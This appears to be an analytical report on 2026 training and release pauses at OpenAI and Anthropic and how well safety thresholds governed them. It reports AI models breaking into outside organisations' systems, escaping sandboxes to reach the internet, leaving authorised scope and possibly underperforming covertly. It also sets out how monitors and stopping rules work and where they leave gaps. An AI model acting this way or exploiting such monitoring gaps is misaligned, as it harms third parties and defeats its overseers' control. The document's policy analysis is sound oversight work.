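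A separate restriction began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra workloads had to meet the company's strictest security standard, and many were still on hold on 18 August because engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release.

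Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, writes that OpenAI's safety framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. Whether OpenAI fully kept this commitment depends on when it took effect. If being unable to rule out the Critical level was enough, the commitment applied from 7 August, yet some Astra training continued under tighter controls. If it applied only from the firm verdict of 1 September, OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to halt anything because it had already strengthened its safeguards.

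OpenAI's public statements also leave some doubt about what caused the pauses. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reports. But its head of research, Mia Glaese, said that everything it was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. The dates support Glaese's account. By 30 July, eight days before OpenAI said Astra might be Critical, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported that Altman said the break-in forced the company to pause training.

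The published threshold also missed the model that did the most damage. OpenAI describes Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, as the first model it has rated Critical, so the research model mainly responsible had not received that rating. That model may not have met the definition, but it could evidently break into other organisations' systems once OpenAI had reduced its safeguards.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. On 18 August it said it was using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Ten days later it restarted the large run, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it published one encouraging result from a test based on the July break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6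 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not name a score that would have kept the large run on hold.

OpenAI also adopted a new stopping rule. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is closer to a complete gate than the Critical threshold because it specifies who decides, how long they have and what happens if they remain unsure.

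The alert itself may take up to 30 minutes, so an agent could work for an hour before anyone stops it. Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule. With ten false alarms a day, teams that cleared 90% of them in time would still have to pause something every day, and colleagues would press them to clear doubtful cases.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the pause on 23 October.

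OpenAI gave more specific grounds for resuming than it had in August. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

OpenAI reported finding no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing from its monitors. There could still be a route that takes some effort, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. Using agents as testers is also a problem, because OpenAI had found that it probably could not catch Astra covertly underperforming. An agent that didn't report a flaw could use it later, so the company would need people or unrelated software to look for flaws too.

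OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Only four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope, so good results for one version evidently don't carry over to the next.

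OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. Whether a model stays within scope depends on how it tends to behave, so the company had no published threshold to compare its test result with. OpenAI shelved one version but continued the series, releasing GPT-6.2 by early December. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) calls that model's debut lacklustre.

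### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's first pause of the year also followed incidents. In late July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company reported that Claude had hacked three organisations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company announced the pause about a month after disclosing the incidents.

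In November, Amodei described three further measures, which some news reports treated as a single delay:

- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.
- It limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

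The release pause is the best defined of these, because it depends on how well a particular safeguard works. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". An assessor could measure how many harmful requests the classifiers miss, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot predict when releases will resume. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

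Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it wanted to meet before pre-training, and will extend the pre-training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, The Straits Times reports, though that figure doesn't measure how many serious flaws remain. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects and has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it will assess their safety and how well people can monitor the results.

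Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but at the industry's recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, it equals less than two points of progress.

Amodei also said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours at the time that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, though some experts thought them exaggerated or mistaken. His statement doesn't strictly rule out a worrying research result, which would not necessarily count as an incident. But Anthropic had already spent months moving engineers to safety work, which fits his explanation that the delay was a planned precaution.

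### How the stops compare

| Stop | Decider | Written trigger beforehand | Measurement | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in, July and August | OpenAI | None; an incident | None against a set level | Model use with code or internet tools in research; two weeks of reinforcement learning | Better isolation and monitoring |
| Astra, from 7 August | OpenAI | Critical cyber level | Early tests could not rule it out | Workloads below the new security standard | Each workload moves to a secure environment |
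| Largest reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | OpenAI | Partly the Astra finding | Smaller runs, with no published pass mark | One planned run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| September pause | OpenAI | None; an incident | None against a set level | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Fixes after trial escapes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No published line | Tests of whether it stayed within scope | Planned public release | None announced |
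| Summer pause | Anthropic | None; incidents | None against a set level | Some training of unreleased models | Anthropic's judgement |
| Pre-training delay, from November | Anthropic | Newly raised internal standards | Security and safety progress | Pre-training of the next model | Anthropic is satisfied in January |
| Release pause, announced in November | Anthropic | Internal standard, no published value | Performance of misuse classifiers | General release of new frontier models | Better classifiers |

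Only the Astra restriction clearly followed a capability threshold that the company had already published. Three stops followed incidents, and three followed a judgement about safeguards or a model's behaviour. The hold on OpenAI's largest run had mixed causes. Counting OpenAI's summer measures as one episode would change the totals but still leave only one case that clearly followed a published threshold.

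The published thresholds are mostly about what a model can do, but most of the failures of 2026 involved containment and behaviour. A company can know exactly how capable a model is and still leave a way out of the test environment. To cover these failures, a framework would need triggers such as an unexplained breach, a monitoring system that stops working, or a set rate of unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a first step towards that.

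The conditions for resuming were even less precise than the triggers. Companies that gave one usually said they would resume once they had improved their safeguards, and they decided for themselves how much improvement was enough. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would let developers resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. A developer whose model failed an evaluation would also notify the others, who would pause related work too. Anthropic's summer pause came soon after OpenAI's, but it followed Anthropic's own incidents.

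Ghosts in the Machine cites a New York Times report that in December the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The request was not a legal order, but it covered a named field of research, which is easier to identify than a level of general intelligence.

### What outsiders cannot see

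Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. They chose when to announce a pause, how much to explain and what to call it. A company could describe a technical delay as a safety measure, or say nothing about a pause that would reveal an embarrassing failure. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

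Even an accurate list of pauses would not show how often companies should have paused and didn't. Suppose one company has ten serious warnings in a year and stops after three, while another has three and stops every time. Outsiders would see three pauses at each. They also never see the releases that staff never proposed, perhaps because they expected the model to fail a test. A threshold may prevent many such releases without public evidence, so the single case in the table probably understates the influence of written thresholds.

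The commercial cost is also unclear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after it announced its delay, so the delay evidently didn't alarm investors that morning. But other news can move a share price, and the shares had been below their initial offer price the week before. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Its annualised revenue was flat from September to November, but an 11-day pause is unlikely to explain much of that.

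### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Companies had also loosened some of their promises, even as they added safeguards elsewhere. Anthropic had pledged to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to PC Gamer, the company now promises to implement safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling risks.

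Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world might become less safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a more careful fourth has a 1% chance, all independently. The combined risk is about 6.8%. If the careful developer pauses and the others don't change, the risk falls to about 5.9%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises each of the other developers' risk from 2% to more than about 2.3%.

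That could happen if the careful developer's safeguards normally set a standard that others copy, or if its customers moved to a more reckless company. But a pause could also reduce the others' risks by persuading governments to act or making it easier for competitors to slow down. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how others would respond, not just on whether competitors exist.

There is also a case for letting companies revise their safety policies. A rule written years earlier may require expensive measures against a danger that has turned out to be minor, and take staff away from a more serious one. But a company has the strongest commercial reason to revise a rule when that rule is about to stop it from going ahead.

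Anthropic had faced this criticism before. In 2023 it promised to define the ASL-4 level of its safety scheme by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and its current one defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds.

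Obsolete's complaint that Anthropic had weakened the promise is stronger than its complaint about secrecy, because a marked-up version of the policy on Anthropic's website discussed the change. But publishing the change doesn't give anyone the power to object before it takes effect. A one-way rule like the one in Soni's system would help, because Anthropic would then need an outsider's approval to loosen its framework.

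Nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for its competitors. Amodei explains such choices as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff and customers, so other companies adopt them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know. This explanation assumes that competitors will follow a good example, while the February argument assumed that they might carry on regardless. Both could be true, since competitors might copy safeguards that are easy to adopt but not a long pause. Anthropic's six-week delay is short enough to test whether competitors will follow without risking most of its lead.

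### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI still pledges to halt at the Critical level, but its framework says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

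The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do little good if criminals can get equally dangerous help elsewhere, and may do harm if they prevent defenders from using the safer product. Critics fear that the least careful company will set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that company only partly answers them, because OpenAI could keep it with safeguards that are only slightly better than very weak ones.

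A series of small adjustments by different companies could also add up, just as small improvements in ability do. OpenAI could guard against this by measuring the increase in risk from a fixed starting date and including the risk other companies had already added.

Early safety frameworks included a similar exception with more duties. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes an "escape clause" in the original proposal that METR, where Painter is policy director, helped develop. A developer could continue if it thought the danger from AI was already intolerably high and that stopping would make it worse. But it would have to notify the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thought companies still needed to specify what calling for intervention would involve.

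These duties would discourage companies from using the exception. A company that wanted to continue for commercial reasons might hesitate to announce that its industry had become intolerably dangerous. OpenAI's clause requires it only to acknowledge publicly that it has changed its safeguards, which is easier to present as routine.

### Why each company watches the others

Axios compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. Suppose each of two companies values racing while the other pauses at 4, a joint pause at 3, a joint race at 1, and pausing while the other races at 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

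Companies that expected an unrestrained race to end in disaster might assign a value of only 2 to racing while the other paused. Each would then prefer to pause if it were confident that the other would too. Reliable information about competitors would be enough to make a joint pause stable, whereas in the standard dilemma someone would also have to punish a company that raced.

OpenAI lacks this information, and complained in its essay of 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether competitors follow comparable standards. Its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model use it covers, so a company that skipped monitoring could run about a fifth more of that use on the same chips. Outside assessors could tell competitors whether each company was using computation for such safeguards without revealing its research.

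In the same essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. On the same day, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In making these promises, none of the three specified what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.
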